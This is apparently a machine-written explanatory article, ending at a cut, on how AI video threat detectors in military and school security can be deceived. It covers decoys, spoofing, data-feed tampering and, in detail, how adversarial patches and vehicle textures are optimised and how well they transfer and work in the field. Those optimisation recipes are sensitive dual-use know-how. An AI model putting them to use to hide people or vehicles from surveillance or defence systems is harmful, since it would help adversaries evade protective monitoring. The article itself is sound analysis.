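# Deceiving AI video threat detection with fake images, spoofed signals and decoy drones

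## How automated video threat detection works and where it can be deceived

Automated video threat detection uses computer vision, software that extracts information from images, to find dangerous objects in camera footage. Military bases use it to watch the surrounding sky for drones. Intelligence staff use it to search aerial video for vehicles. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026) lists vehicle detection and border monitoring among the military uses of drones. Schools and other guarded sites run it on security cameras to spot guns. Strike drones, and interceptors that hunt other drones, can carry the software on board and use it to steer.

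Automated video threat detection is attractive mostly because it saves labour. In CBS News' *27J Schools incorporate AI system to detect guns*, the security director of a Colorado school district says he has nobody to watch the cameras around the clock. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Baltimore County, Maryland, connected one such product to more than 7,000 cameras. At just one image per second from each camera, the software would examine some 600 million images a day.

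An adversary who knows that software is monitoring the video can try to deceive it into missing a real threat or reporting a false one. To do this, the adversary exploits weaknesses in the steps that turn an image into an alert.

### From camera to response

A camera produces video as a series of still images, called frames, often at 25 or 30 per second. The software receives each frame as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of every pixel.

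The frame goes first to the detector, a trained model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "drone" or "bird", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on self-driving cars, write a camera detector's output as a set of triples, each containing a box, a class and a score. The later stages mostly work from these triples, not from the scene. Detectors come in two main designs, which *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) calls single-stage and two-stage. Single-stage models, such as the widely used YOLO family, predict boxes and classes in one pass over the image. Two-stage models first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region.

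Either way, the raw output usually contains far more boxes than there are objects, most of them with very low scores. The software discards every box that scores below a set value, the confidence threshold. It then removes duplicates, since one drone often gets several overlapping boxes. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a fixed proportion, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Some newer designs learn to output one box per object and skip this step. Errors can remain after filtering. When *UAV-DETR* (2026) compared detectors on anti-drone images, an older single-stage model put redundant boxes on one real drone, missed another and raised a false alarm, all in the same scene.

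A score of 0.9 can be read as meaning that nine in ten such boxes are right only if somebody has calibrated the scores by comparing them with the system's hit rate on scenes like those it will face. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026) describes a simulated radio sensor that reports drones to a counter-drone command system. The sensor attaches a confidence to each detection but none to a drone's path or identity, because confidence figures for those had not been calibrated.

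Tracking software then links detections in successive frames into the path of one object. The tracker predicts where each known object should be in the new frame and looks for a box that fits. This lets the system use weak detections. *Project SCOUT* (2026), which describes an interceptor drone for perimeter defence, reports that its YOLO detector lost confidence at close range, where the target changes size and shape quickly and motion blurs it. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.06 let the tracker recover low-scoring boxes that fitted the target's past path. A tracker also reduces the effect of brief errors. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) points out that hiding a person from the detector in one frame may achieve little if the system picks up the same person again later. Trackers can also make mistakes, such as swapping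 the identities of two objects. Many systems add sensor fusion, which combines the outputs of several sensors, such as a camera, a thermal camera and a radar, into one decision.

When a detection or a track meets the system's rules, the software issues an alert, which in most security uses a person then reviews. Omnilert, whose product Baltimore County uses, has its own staff check flagged images before passing them to school safety officials, who decide whether to involve the police. This process failed at Kenwood High School in October 2025. The software flagged a student who had been eating a bag of Doritos, allegedly with a 90 per cent probability of a gun, and Omnilert's reviewers passed the alert on. According to the Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) timeline, the alert came at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled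 it. At 7:17 the principal nevertheless reported the alert to the school's police officer, and at 7:23 the first patrol officer arrived to look for a suspicious person with a weapon. Matthews reports that a lawsuit alleges that officers with drawn guns handcuffed four teenagers, and that the principal had never acknowledged the cancellation.

Khan and colleagues describe a general weakness of such pipelines: each stage relies on the previous one being correct. Kenwood differs slightly because the reviewers did catch the error, but it got past them by another route. On an interceptor, there is hardly time for review. SCOUT's detector published its results about 32 times a second, and the drone steered by them.

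### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A miss, or false negative, is a real threat that the system does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of a threat where there is none. Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, because it removes low-confidence boxes around birds, glare and treetops as well as those around distant drones that cover only a few pixels. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect.

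Adjusting the detection threshold may not make a detector useful to a guard, because a low threshold can let through too many false detections and a higher one can lose nearly all the correct ones. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) tested its methods on 121 video sequences with about 28,000 labelled drone positions. With the threshold at 0.001, one version of its colour-camera detector produced correct boxes but also about 16,500 false ones. At 0.1 or 0.3, almost none of the correct detections survived the tracking stage, partly because the tracker had a separate threshold and started a new track only from a box that scored above 0.7.

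When the scores separate drones from clutter well, a threshold can remove false alarms while missing far fewer real drones. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026) looked for drones in radio data from 5G base stations rather than in video, but the logic is the same. It computed two confidence scores for each object and set both thresholds so that about 95 per cent of real drones scored above them. The number of false objects fell from 61.34 per frame to 2.58. The detector's quality therefore limits how well any threshold can balance missed threats against false alarms. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does, so the guards of an ammunition store will tolerate more false alarms than a school can.

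### Rare threats and the share of alerts that are real

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose 10,000 objects cross the airspace around a base and 10 of them are hostile. The system flags 95 per cent of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The adversary then adds 100 decoys, which are real objects built to be mistaken for something more valuable or more dangerous. The system flags 95 per cent of these too.

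| Objects | Number | Share flagged | Expected alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 1% | 99.9 |
| *Total without decoys* | 10,000 | | 109.4 |
| Decoys | 100 | 95% | 95.0 |
| *Total with decoys* | 10,100 | | 204.4 |

Without decoys, 9.5 of 109.4 alerts are real, or about 9 per cent. Decoys raise the total to 204.4 alerts, which lowers the real share to about 5 per cent. The system still catches the same number of hostile objects, but the guards have nearly twice as many alerts to check.

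Better software helps much more against birds than against decoys. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of harmless objects, about half of all alerts would be real in the case without decoys. With the decoys in the air, even a detector that never flagged a bird would produce 104.5 alerts, of which only 9.5 would be real, which is 9 per cent again. Raising the threshold does not help either, because a threshold high enough to exclude a decoy that scores like an attack drone would also exclude the attack drone. The defender needs to measure something that differs between the two.

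In schools, too, few of the objects that gun detection software flags lead to police action. According to Matthews's summary, Maryland's inspector general for education found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that reached Baltimore County's schools over two years, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same stream of images, fewer than one flag in 2,500 led to such a call. The remaining flags were not all errors, since some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look. In KTNV's *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security*, an executive of ZeroEyes, another supplier, says that the company sent clients about 4,000 alerts in 2026 and that more than 160 of them, or roughly 4 per cent, led to police apprehensions. But this is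 the company's own count, it covers only alerts that had already passed human review, and an apprehension does not prove that there was a gun.

### Where deception enters, and what it is for

An adversary can put false information into the chain at the scene, at the sensor or in the data feed.

Deception in the scene changes the physical objects in front of the camera. A crew might cover their vehicle's roof with an adversarial pattern, a printed or painted design computed to make a detector err, or an army might send up decoys. The camera still works correctly, but the scene it records is misleading.

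An attack on the sensor corrupts the measurement without changing the scene. Khan and colleagues collect examples from research on cars, including lasers and sound waves that disturb a camera's image and radio signals that make a radar report a nonexistent obstacle. Such attacks are a form of spoofing, which means giving a detection system false input so that it reports something untrue. False radar echoes matter to video detection wherever sensor fusion uses one sensor's readings to confirm another's.

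The data feed is everything between the sensor and the detector: cables, radio links, recorders and computers. An attacker needs access to this equipment to alter or replace the digital images. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar machines, includes an attack that intercepts camera data before the computer's operating system processes it. Khan and colleagues divide attacks only between the physical world and the sensor, but the feed deserves its own category in defence because military video often travels a long way by radio and because the remedies differ. Authentication can expose an image swapped in transit, but it will accept a genuine picture of a decoy.

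The adversary uses each of these routes to cause a miss or a false alarm. Researchers distinguish hiding attacks, which remove a real object from the detector's output, from appearing attacks, which add a false one. Changing an object's label can have either effect. If the detector labels a tank as a lorry, it misses the tank, and if it labels a lorry as a tank, it raises a false alarm.

| Entry point | To hide a real threat | To create a false one |
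|---|---|---|
| Scene | An adversarial pattern on a vehicle | A decoy drone |
| Sensor | Interference that spoils the part of the image where the target is | A radar echo from an aircraft that does not exist |
| Data feed | Old footage of an empty road in place of the live picture | Fabricated footage of an attack |

Research covers the routes in this table unevenly. Of the 48 studies of road vehicles that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 41 manipulated the raw input of a sensor. Most of the 48 ran their tests in simulation or on recorded data, so the successes they report were often achieved only on a computer. The table leaves out poisoning, in which an attacker who can tamper with the training data can plant errors in a model before anyone deploys it. Poisoning, a term used in the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025), alters the detector itself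 rather than its input.

### Ordinary error and jamming

Detectors often fail even when no one is trying to deceive them. *Securing the Skies* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of anti-drone methods, lists a detector whose average precision was 0.970 on one public collection of drone videos and 0.498 on another, which tests whether software can tell drones from birds. Average precision summarizes performance over all thresholds, and 1 is perfect. A bad camera angle may be enough to cause a miss. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) describes a fatal shooting in January 2025 at a Nashville school where Omnilert's software was running. According to the company, the gunman did not brandish his weapon in view of any camera that the software monitored.

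False alarms can be hard to classify as errors, pranks or deceptions, because the difference depends on intent, which the image does not show. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, reports that the alert also got past ZeroEyes' human analysts. The principal later asked parents to warn their children against pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student may have been holding the clarinet like one.

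If a detector misses 5 per cent of drones at random, the chance that it misses four in a row is about 6 in a million. That calculation does not apply when an adversary finds out which paint, background or angle of approach causes misses and uses it on all four drones. The average error rate from a test set then does not predict how many drones the detector will miss.

Jamming denies the defender information, for instance by drowning a video link in noise, whereas deception supplies false information. NIST similarly distinguishes an availability breakdown, in which users lose timely and reliable access to a system, from an integrity violation, in which the system keeps running and produces the output that the attacker wants. Khanfor and colleagues also list the jamming of a drone's radio channel separately from the spoofing and injection of messages. An operator can see from a dead screen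 that something is wrong, while a successful deception looks like a normal day or a normal alert. An attacker can also combine the two, since a defender who has lost one sensor to jamming must rely more on the others, and one of those may be under deception.

### What the attacker knows about the detector

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model. Using their own copy, attackers can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the confidence score, alter the image to lower it, and repeat until the box's score falls below the threshold. NIST calls full knowledge a very strong assumption and says the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

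A black-box attack requires no knowledge of the model's architecture or trained parameters. Some black-box methods send the model many trial images and learn from its outputs, and NIST reports that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. These methods are better suited to attacking a commercial online service than an air-defence post, which does not return scores to the enemy. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the model's architecture but not its trained parameters. This is realistic for defence systems that start from public components, such as SCOUT, whose engineers trained a YOLO model on existing drone datasets.

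An attacker who cannot query the target can still rely on transfer, where an attack computed on one model also works against another, or an attack computed digitally also works in the physical world. The attacker usually trains a substitute model, computes a white-box attack against it, and uses the result on the real target. This can work because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. It can also fail, and the attacker may not find out until the vehicle is in view of the enemy's camera. Among the road-vehicle studies of Khan and colleagues, black-box attacks mostly targeted cameras, while attacks on radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, mostly assumed white-box knowledge.

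Much deception can be done without an AI model. A decoy works because it shares the real object's signature, meaning how that object appears to a given sensor, and its builder need not know which detector will be used. Evidence from outside defence suggests that attackers prefer such simple methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring pictures, without using optimisation.

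## Printed patterns that hide an object from a detector

To make a printed adversarial pattern, an attacker uses a computer to search for the arrangement of colours that lowers a detector's scores most. The attacker then prints the pattern and lays it on a vehicle, wears it or sets it up nearby. A person watching the footage will still see the vehicle, often with a garish square on its roof.

### Why a detector reacts where a person does not

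The simplest explanation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which starts with a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker slightly raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount, each change increases the total. The total increase grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes noticeably.

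An image of 416 by 416 pixels, a common input size for YOLO detectors, contains 519,168 colour values. If all the weights were equally large, changes matched to the weights would shift the total about 720 times as far as random changes of the same size typically would, because random changes mostly cancel out. A computed change can therefore be a powerful attack even though random noise of the same strength is a weak one.

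Detectors are more complicated than a linear model, and Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still no widely accepted explanation for adversarial examples in deep networks. According to an influential 2019 account, discussed in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), models rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the right label in ordinary images but that a small change can destroy. For instance, a fine texture might identify lorries well in the training images but mean nothing to a person.

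Gorton and Lewis emphasize superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference stays small in ordinary images, but an attacker can slightly activate many interfering features at once, and the side effects add up. They tested this idea on a toy network that represented 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced both the superposition and the vulnerability. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether such training reduced superposition, and they had to measure that indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient to make a model vulnerable but not necessary. It also suggests why attacks transfer between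 models. Correlations in the training data influence how features overlap, so models that learn from similar data may share weaknesses.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that subtly altered images have some effect on people too, but notes that an observer might well dismiss the changes as a flaw in the image. According to *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people can reliably predict which label a machine will give to an adversarial image, though guessing the label from a short list is different from making the same mistake. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this finding, because the agreement between people and machines fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and the answers on offer.

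The dispute matters little for a hiding patch, which anyone can see. A patch completely changes a small part of the picture instead of slightly changing the whole, so a viewer can still recognise an aircraft by its wings and tail.

### How the attacker computes the pattern

This is a white-box attack, so the attacker needs a copy of the detector, along with images of the kind of object to hide. A program pastes a patch of random colours onto the objects, runs the detector and calculates the gradient, which is how much a slight change to each pixel of the patch would change the detection score. It then adjusts the pixels to lower the score and repeats the process with new images. Engineers use the same calculation to train detectors, but they adjust the model's weights, which the attacker leaves unchanged.

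A low score on the computer is not enough, since the pattern also has to survive a printer and a camera. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, combined these requirements in one objective when they set out to hide people from YOLOv2 behind a square of cardboard about 40 centimetres wide. Their program looks for the patch P that makes the following sum as small as possible:

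L(P) = E[S(P)] + α · N(P) + β · V(P)

S(P) is the highest objectness score in the image. YOLOv2 gives every candidate box an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object, and separate scores for the classes. The objective uses the highest score rather than the average because a single box above the threshold is enough for a detection, and that box would barely raise an average over hundreds of empty ones.

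N(P) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each pixel of the patch, the program measures the distance to the nearest colour on a list of printable colours, then adds up these distances. Without this term, the search could settle on colours that print differently, and the printed patch would not match the one tested on the computer.

The total variation, V(P), penalises abrupt colour changes. For each pixel, it squares the differences from the pixels below and to the right, adds the squares and takes the square root. It then sums the results over the patch. Speckle therefore scores higher than smooth colour. This matters because a distant camera blends neighbouring points together, which would wipe out a pattern of fine speckle.

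The E stands for an average over the training images and over random changes to the patch. Thys and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees each way, varied its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise. Researchers call this technique expectation over transformation. A patch computed for one photograph may fail when the wearer turns or the light changes, so minimizing the average score favors a patch that works fairly well in many conditions, though perhaps not perfectly in any. The numbers α and β set the weight of the two penalties, and if they are too high, the patch prints well but doesn't hide the wearer.

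Thys and colleagues also made patches to lower the score for the class "person", or the product of that score and objectness. They pasted the patches digitally onto test photographs and counted how many people YOLOv2 still found at a confidence threshold of 0.4. It found 26 per cent with the patch that lowered objectness, 39 per cent with the patch that lowered the product, and 78 per cent with the patch that lowered the class score alone. With a patch of random noise it found 87 per cent, so most of the effect came from the computed pattern and not from covering part of the body. These percentages are relative to what the detector found in the unaltered photographs, not to a human count.

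Lowering the class score worked badly because it tended to make the detector classify the person as something else. One patch made this way came to resemble a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 reported a teddy bear. Such a patch is less likely to transfer to a model that has no class for teddy bears. Lowering objectness avoids this problem, but the patches still did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. Thys and colleagues filmed people with a printed patch and judged that it worked quite well if held in the right position, but they gave no success rate.

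### From the corner of a picture to the back of an aircraft

The first adversarial patches targeted classifiers, which give the whole image a single label. In 2017, Google researchers made a sticker that caused classifiers to label images "toaster". Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the same kind of patch on Faster R-CNN in *DPATCH*, and the detector still found the other objects. Faster R-CNN examines about 20,000 regions of an image, so a patch that changes the label of one region leaves thousands of others unchanged.

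Their own patch, DPatch, attacked the boxes as well as the labels. When computing the patch, Liu and colleagues defined the correct answer for every image as only a single box around the patch. The patch was a square of at most 40 by 40 pixels in their main tests, usually in the top left corner of the image, and did not need to touch the objects it hid. They measured the result in mean average precision, the average precision for each object class averaged over all classes. A patch targeting the label "tv" cut Faster R-CNN's score from 0.751 to about 0.01.

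A version of DPatch without a chosen label did nearly as well. The detectors found almost nothing, though the published figures disagree on the exact scores. Faster R-CNN's score fell to 0 according to the paper's text, but to 0.029 according to its table. YOLO's overall score fell from 0.657 to 0 in the table, but the table's scores for the separate classes average 0.034. DPatch also transferred between detectors. A patch computed on YOLO cut Faster R-CNN's score to 0.017, and one computed on Faster R-CNN cut YOLO's to nearly zero.

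DPatch could not have been printed. Lee and Kolter (2019) pointed out in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* that the method never restricted the pixels to values that an image can contain. When they added that restriction and repeated the attack on YOLOv3, mean average precision fell only from 0.554 to 0.396. They suspected that the DPatch objective was at fault, because a detector can largely satisfy it by recognising the patch while still reporting everything else in the picture.

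Lee and Kolter therefore dropped the invented answer and increased the detector's error on the real objects. If J is that error, each step of their method is:

P ← clip(P + η · sign(gradient of J))

The sign keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel, η sets the step size, and clipping returns any impossible colour to the valid range. The program varied the patch's position, size, angle and brightness during optimisation. With the finished patch placed at random in the image, YOLOv3's mean average precision fell from 0.554 to 0.138. Those figures include boxes with very low scores. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the default for live video, mean average precision fell from 0.409 to 0.072. Most of the detector's candidate boxes had moved to the patch.

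An adversary could thus hide several objects without touching any of them, for instance with a sign beside a road. Lee and Kolter printed the patch on ordinary paper and showed that it suppressed detections in live webcam video, including of moving objects. The patch had less effect on objects farther from it. When it was at the side of the picture, they had to enlarge it to suppress distant detections, and it failed against those with high enough confidence. Size would be a serious problem outdoors. The patch measured 80 to 120 pixels across in a picture 416 pixels wide. At the same proportions, a drone camera covering a strip of ground 100 metres wide would require a patch 19 to 29 metres across.

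In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues again placed the patch on the object. The team, which included staff of the Dutch research organisation TNO and the Dutch defence ministry, wanted to know whether a small patch could replace a camouflage net on an aircraft. They used the objective of Thys and colleagues against a YOLOv2 model trained on aerial and satellite images. Because an aircraft on the ground can point in any direction, the program rotated the patch through 360 degrees, which made the finished patterns mostly circular.

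The team tested each pattern on 850 images containing aircraft and compared it with a same-sized patch of random noise. Because the team treated the detector's output on the unaltered images as correct, average precision without a patch was 1 by definition.

| Patch | Size relative to the aircraft's box | Average precision with random noise | Average precision with computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
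| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 0.523 | 0.056 |
| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 0.940 | 0.378 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 0.990 | 0.833 |

The large patch hid aircraft best, but much of its effect came from covering them, since a large patch of random noise also cut average precision by almost half. The small patch shows the effect of the pattern more clearly. In one image of jet fighters, the detector's confidence scores were mostly between 0.45 and 0.78 with noise patches, and nearly all between 0.01 and 0.04 with the computed patches. A patch beside the aircraft was much less effective, and two smaller patches were no more effective than a single small one.

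Adhikari and colleagues did not print a patch or put one on a real aircraft. They expected a similar effect in reality because earlier printed patches had hidden people from detectors. They also hoped their patches would work on other detectors, citing a study in which patterns computed on YOLO also fooled Faster R-CNN. Thys and colleagues had found that their own patch did not transfer well, so it was still unclear how well a pattern would work on an unknown detector.

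### Textures for a camera that moves

Seen from a drone, a flat patch on a roof shrinks as the drone climbs and narrows to a strip as it descends. Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that success with one camera or at one distance does not support strong claims about real use. Recent work has therefore moved from patches to textures that cover the whole object. A program simulates the object in three dimensions, wraps the texture around it and computes the pattern over many camera positions.

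In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to clothing meant to hide a person from a drone. Unlike the older objective, theirs minimises the overlap between the real person and any box that the detector labels "person" above the confidence threshold. They argue that a detector may still draw an accurate box after an attack has lowered its confidence. Two further terms keep the texture close to a set of military colours, such as jungle green or desert yellow, and control its local contrast. During training, the program turned the figure through all directions and varied its size and lighting.

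The table shows how often each detector failed to find the person in simulated images, for one texture computed on Faster R-CNN and another computed on YOLOv8.

| Detector | Missed, texture computed on Faster R-CNN | Missed, texture computed on YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93.0% | 53.7% |
| Mask R-CNN | 95.6% | 78.7% |
| FCOS | 95.6% | 68.5% |
| RetinaNet | 89.7% | 58.0% |
| SSD | 78.4% | 57.1% |
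| YOLOv8 | 66.1% | 66.9% |
| YOLOv9 | 56.3% | 13.6% |
| YOLOv3 | 40.3% | 24.6% |

These rates include some people the detectors would have missed anyway. SSD missed at least 24 per cent of people with every pattern tested, while YOLOv9 missed almost none with the weakest patterns. The results also varied greatly with the model used to compute the texture. The texture computed on YOLOv8 hid people from YOLOv9, a related model, in only 14 per cent of cases. With textures computed on YOLOv8, an older method, UV-Attack, did better than Yan and colleagues' method on five of the eight detectors, although they describe theirs as better than all its rivals.

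Training without varying the size of the figure lowered the success rate on Faster R-CNN from 93 to 59 per cent. The simulated camera viewed the person from only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, which suits a low or distant drone but not one overhead. Yan and colleagues also printed the texture on a shirt and trousers and filmed the outfit from a drone. They report that it remained effective on five detectors as the wearer's pose and distance changed, but they filmed only one wearer and did not compare the outfit with ordinary clothes.

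The most thorough of these studies for vehicles is *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Its program builds a digital model of the vehicle from photographs and separates the colour of the paint from the light that falls on it, so it can show the same paint at noon, at dusk or in fog. A pattern can score well on average across views and still fail completely from certain angles, and the study found that three earlier methods failed from much the same ones. The program therefore records the angles, distances and lighting conditions in which the pattern has done badly, and trains the pattern on those more often.

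They computed the pattern on YOLOv3 and tested it in a driving simulator with 4,320 images covering six kinds of weather, four distances from 5 to 20 metres, ten camera angles from level to directly overhead, and 18 directions around the car. The table gives average precision.

| Detector | Plain car | Car with computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| YOLOX | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.57 | 0.02 |
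| Mask R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| PVT | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| DINO | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| GLIP | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The pattern transferred almost perfectly to four of the seven other detectors. It was far less effective against DINO and GLIP, which Lou and colleagues class as vision foundation models and which were also the best at finding the plain car. Replacing an old detector with either model would give a defender a good deal of protection against this pattern, but the test doesn't show how well either model would resist a pattern computed directly on it.

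To test the pattern outside the simulator, Lou and colleagues put stickers of it on a 1:24 scale model car and photographed the car about 1,200 times from 20 to 50 centimetres away, which corresponds to roughly 5 to 12 metres for a real car. YOLOv3's average precision fell from 0.91 for the plain car to 0.28 with the pattern. This 69 per cent drop was smaller than the 96 per cent drop in the simulator, even though the pattern had been computed on YOLOv3 itself. The pattern worked better in normal light, where average precision was 0.18, than in low light, where it was 0.36. Low light weakened some older patterns much more. With one of them, average precision was 0.23 in normal light and 0.82 in low light.

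### Camouflage and unfamiliar paint

Ordinary camouflage hides an object by making it resemble its surroundings or by breaking up its outline. It works on people and can also work on detectors, because both rely on the object's shape. But it can need a lot of material. Adhikari and colleagues note that crews cannot quickly cover a large aircraft with a net, and that the outline may still be recognisable afterwards. A computed patch, by contrast, can cover only 1 per cent of the aircraft's bounding box and leave the outline fully visible.

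A computed patch is useful mainly when software decides which images a person sees. In the workflow that Adhikari and colleagues describe, the operator checks what the detector has flagged and never sees an aircraft that the detector missed. If someone looks at the raw footage, a brightly coloured patch may draw attention to the object it is meant to hide.

Some designs try to deceive both the software and human viewers. Kong, Liang and Ren (2024), in *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, used an image generator to make a car-roof patch that matched the colours of its surroundings and used its texture to attack the detector. In digital tests, the detector's mean average precision with this patch was within two percentage points of its score with a conspicuous patch. Adhikari and colleagues had found that their less colourful patch lost most of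 its effect. Yan and colleagues added colour and contrast terms that brought their texture closer to the background, raising a similarity score from 64 to 75 per cent, but they do not report how much this weakened the attack.

Paint can also defeat a detector because it is unfamiliar. A model trained mostly on green and grey lorries may miss a pink one, even though nobody computed the colour to fool it. The defender can close this gap in the training data by adding pictures of pink lorries. Retraining can also weaken a computed pattern, but the attacker can then compute a new one against the retrained model. It is hard to tell from a photograph alone whether a paint scheme, such as the stripes on lorries seen in the field, is a computed pattern or just unfamiliar to the detector.

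An experiment can separate them by comparing the computed pattern with an unoptimised one of the same size. Thys and Adhikari both used noise patches for this, but these were imperfect controls. Adhikari's noise was grey on average, whereas the computed patches had strong colours, so part of their advantage may have come from the colours rather than the arrangement. A shuffled copy of the computed pattern would be a stricter control, because it has the same colours. Neither of the 2026 studies reports a test with an uncomputed texture, but the older patterns they use for comparison are a rough substitute. In the simulator, an older pattern that covered the whole car lowered YOLOv3's average precision only from 0.53 to 0.50, which suggests that strange paint alone did not confuse that detector much.

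## Whether hiding patterns work in the field

Much of the evidence that printed patterns work comes from simulators, edited photographs and filming at close range. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

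The analysis is based on an imagined conflict in which US forces use cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable enemy asset. People can examine only a small share of the data, so software searches all of it and people check what it flags. The enemy wants the software to miss the asset.

Zhang and colleagues gave four reasons why a computed pattern is a poor way to achieve this:

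- The enemy needs a lot of information about the model to compute a good pattern.
- The enemy has to change physical objects. Altering the images directly would take access to the US network, and an intruder with that access could do more destructive things.
- The enemy cannot choose the distance or angle from which the camera looks.
- There are often cheaper, more practical and more effective ways to hide.

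The team left decoys for later work, so its conclusion covers only misses and not false alarms.

### How much the attacker needs to know

Zhang and colleagues tested how much an attacker's knowledge helps, using CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny pictures that each show one object, such as a car, a ship or a dog. They trained a small neural network to sort the pictures into ten classes, and it was 73 per cent accurate. They then attacked the network, giving the attacker five different levels of knowledge. An attacker without access to the model trained a substitute and used it to compute the attack. In each case, the attack shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that increased the error.

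| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and its architecture | 10% |
| Its architecture only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would score 10 per cent, so even the attacker who knew nothing removed most of the model's accuracy above chance. An attacker with full knowledge lowered the score by only another ten percentage points. When the team blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 per cent.

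This weakens the argument that defenders are protected when attackers don't know their model. Zhang and colleagues accept that an enemy can develop effective attacks without knowing the model, though they still list the need for detailed knowledge among the obstacles. They suggest that CIFAR-10 may be so uniform that models trained on it turn out much alike. The attacker in this test could also change every pixel of a digital picture, which a printed pattern cannot do.

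Simulation results vary much more for detectors. The clothing textures of Yan and colleagues and the car pattern of Lou and colleagues transferred well to some detectors and poorly to others, so an attacker without access to the enemy's detector can't be sure a pattern will fool it.

### The Jeep in the desert

For the physical test, the RAND team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open desert. A professional photographer filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team fixed printed patches to the Jeep in some runs and laid them along its route in others. It then ran the footage through three Faster R-CNN detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images. The team designed the patches using Lee and Kolter's method and full knowledge of the detectors, which gave the attacker the best possible chance.

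In computer tests, the patches cut detection to nearly zero for all three detectors. The printed patches interfered with detection only up to about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could not resolve their patterns from higher up. Even at 100 feet, the published example frames show two detectors drawing two boxes on the Jeep instead of one, an error that would hardly hide it from a guard who checks the alerts.

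Printing explains only part of the difference between the digital and printed results. In the digital test, the team pasted patches onto images from the datasets used to train the detectors. The film showed a Jeep, a vehicle none of the detectors had a class for, in a landscape unlike the training images of two of them. One detector often labelled the Jeep a building. Zhang and colleagues published no detection rates for the film, so the 100-foot limit is an approximate observation.

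They reasoned from this limit that an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields to hide something from surveillance aircraft, which may fly at 25,000 feet and watch from up to 250 kilometres away. Only a nearly stationary target could use such a patch. They added that even a patch that worked in 99 per cent of frames would leave enough detections for software to follow a moving vehicle.

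The football field estimate depends on the lens. A pattern fails when too few pixels fall on it, and surveillance aircraft carry long lenses to put more pixels on each vehicle. A lens that made the distant Jeep look as large as it did from 100 feet would enlarge the patch equally. The defender still has an advantage, because a detector may recognise a vehicle from fewer pixels than the pattern needs to work. In a coarser picture, the colours of a small patch blend together while the vehicle's outline stays clear. Zhang and colleagues recommend exploiting this by running detectors on enlarged and reduced copies of each image.

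### Sheets of paper on car roofs

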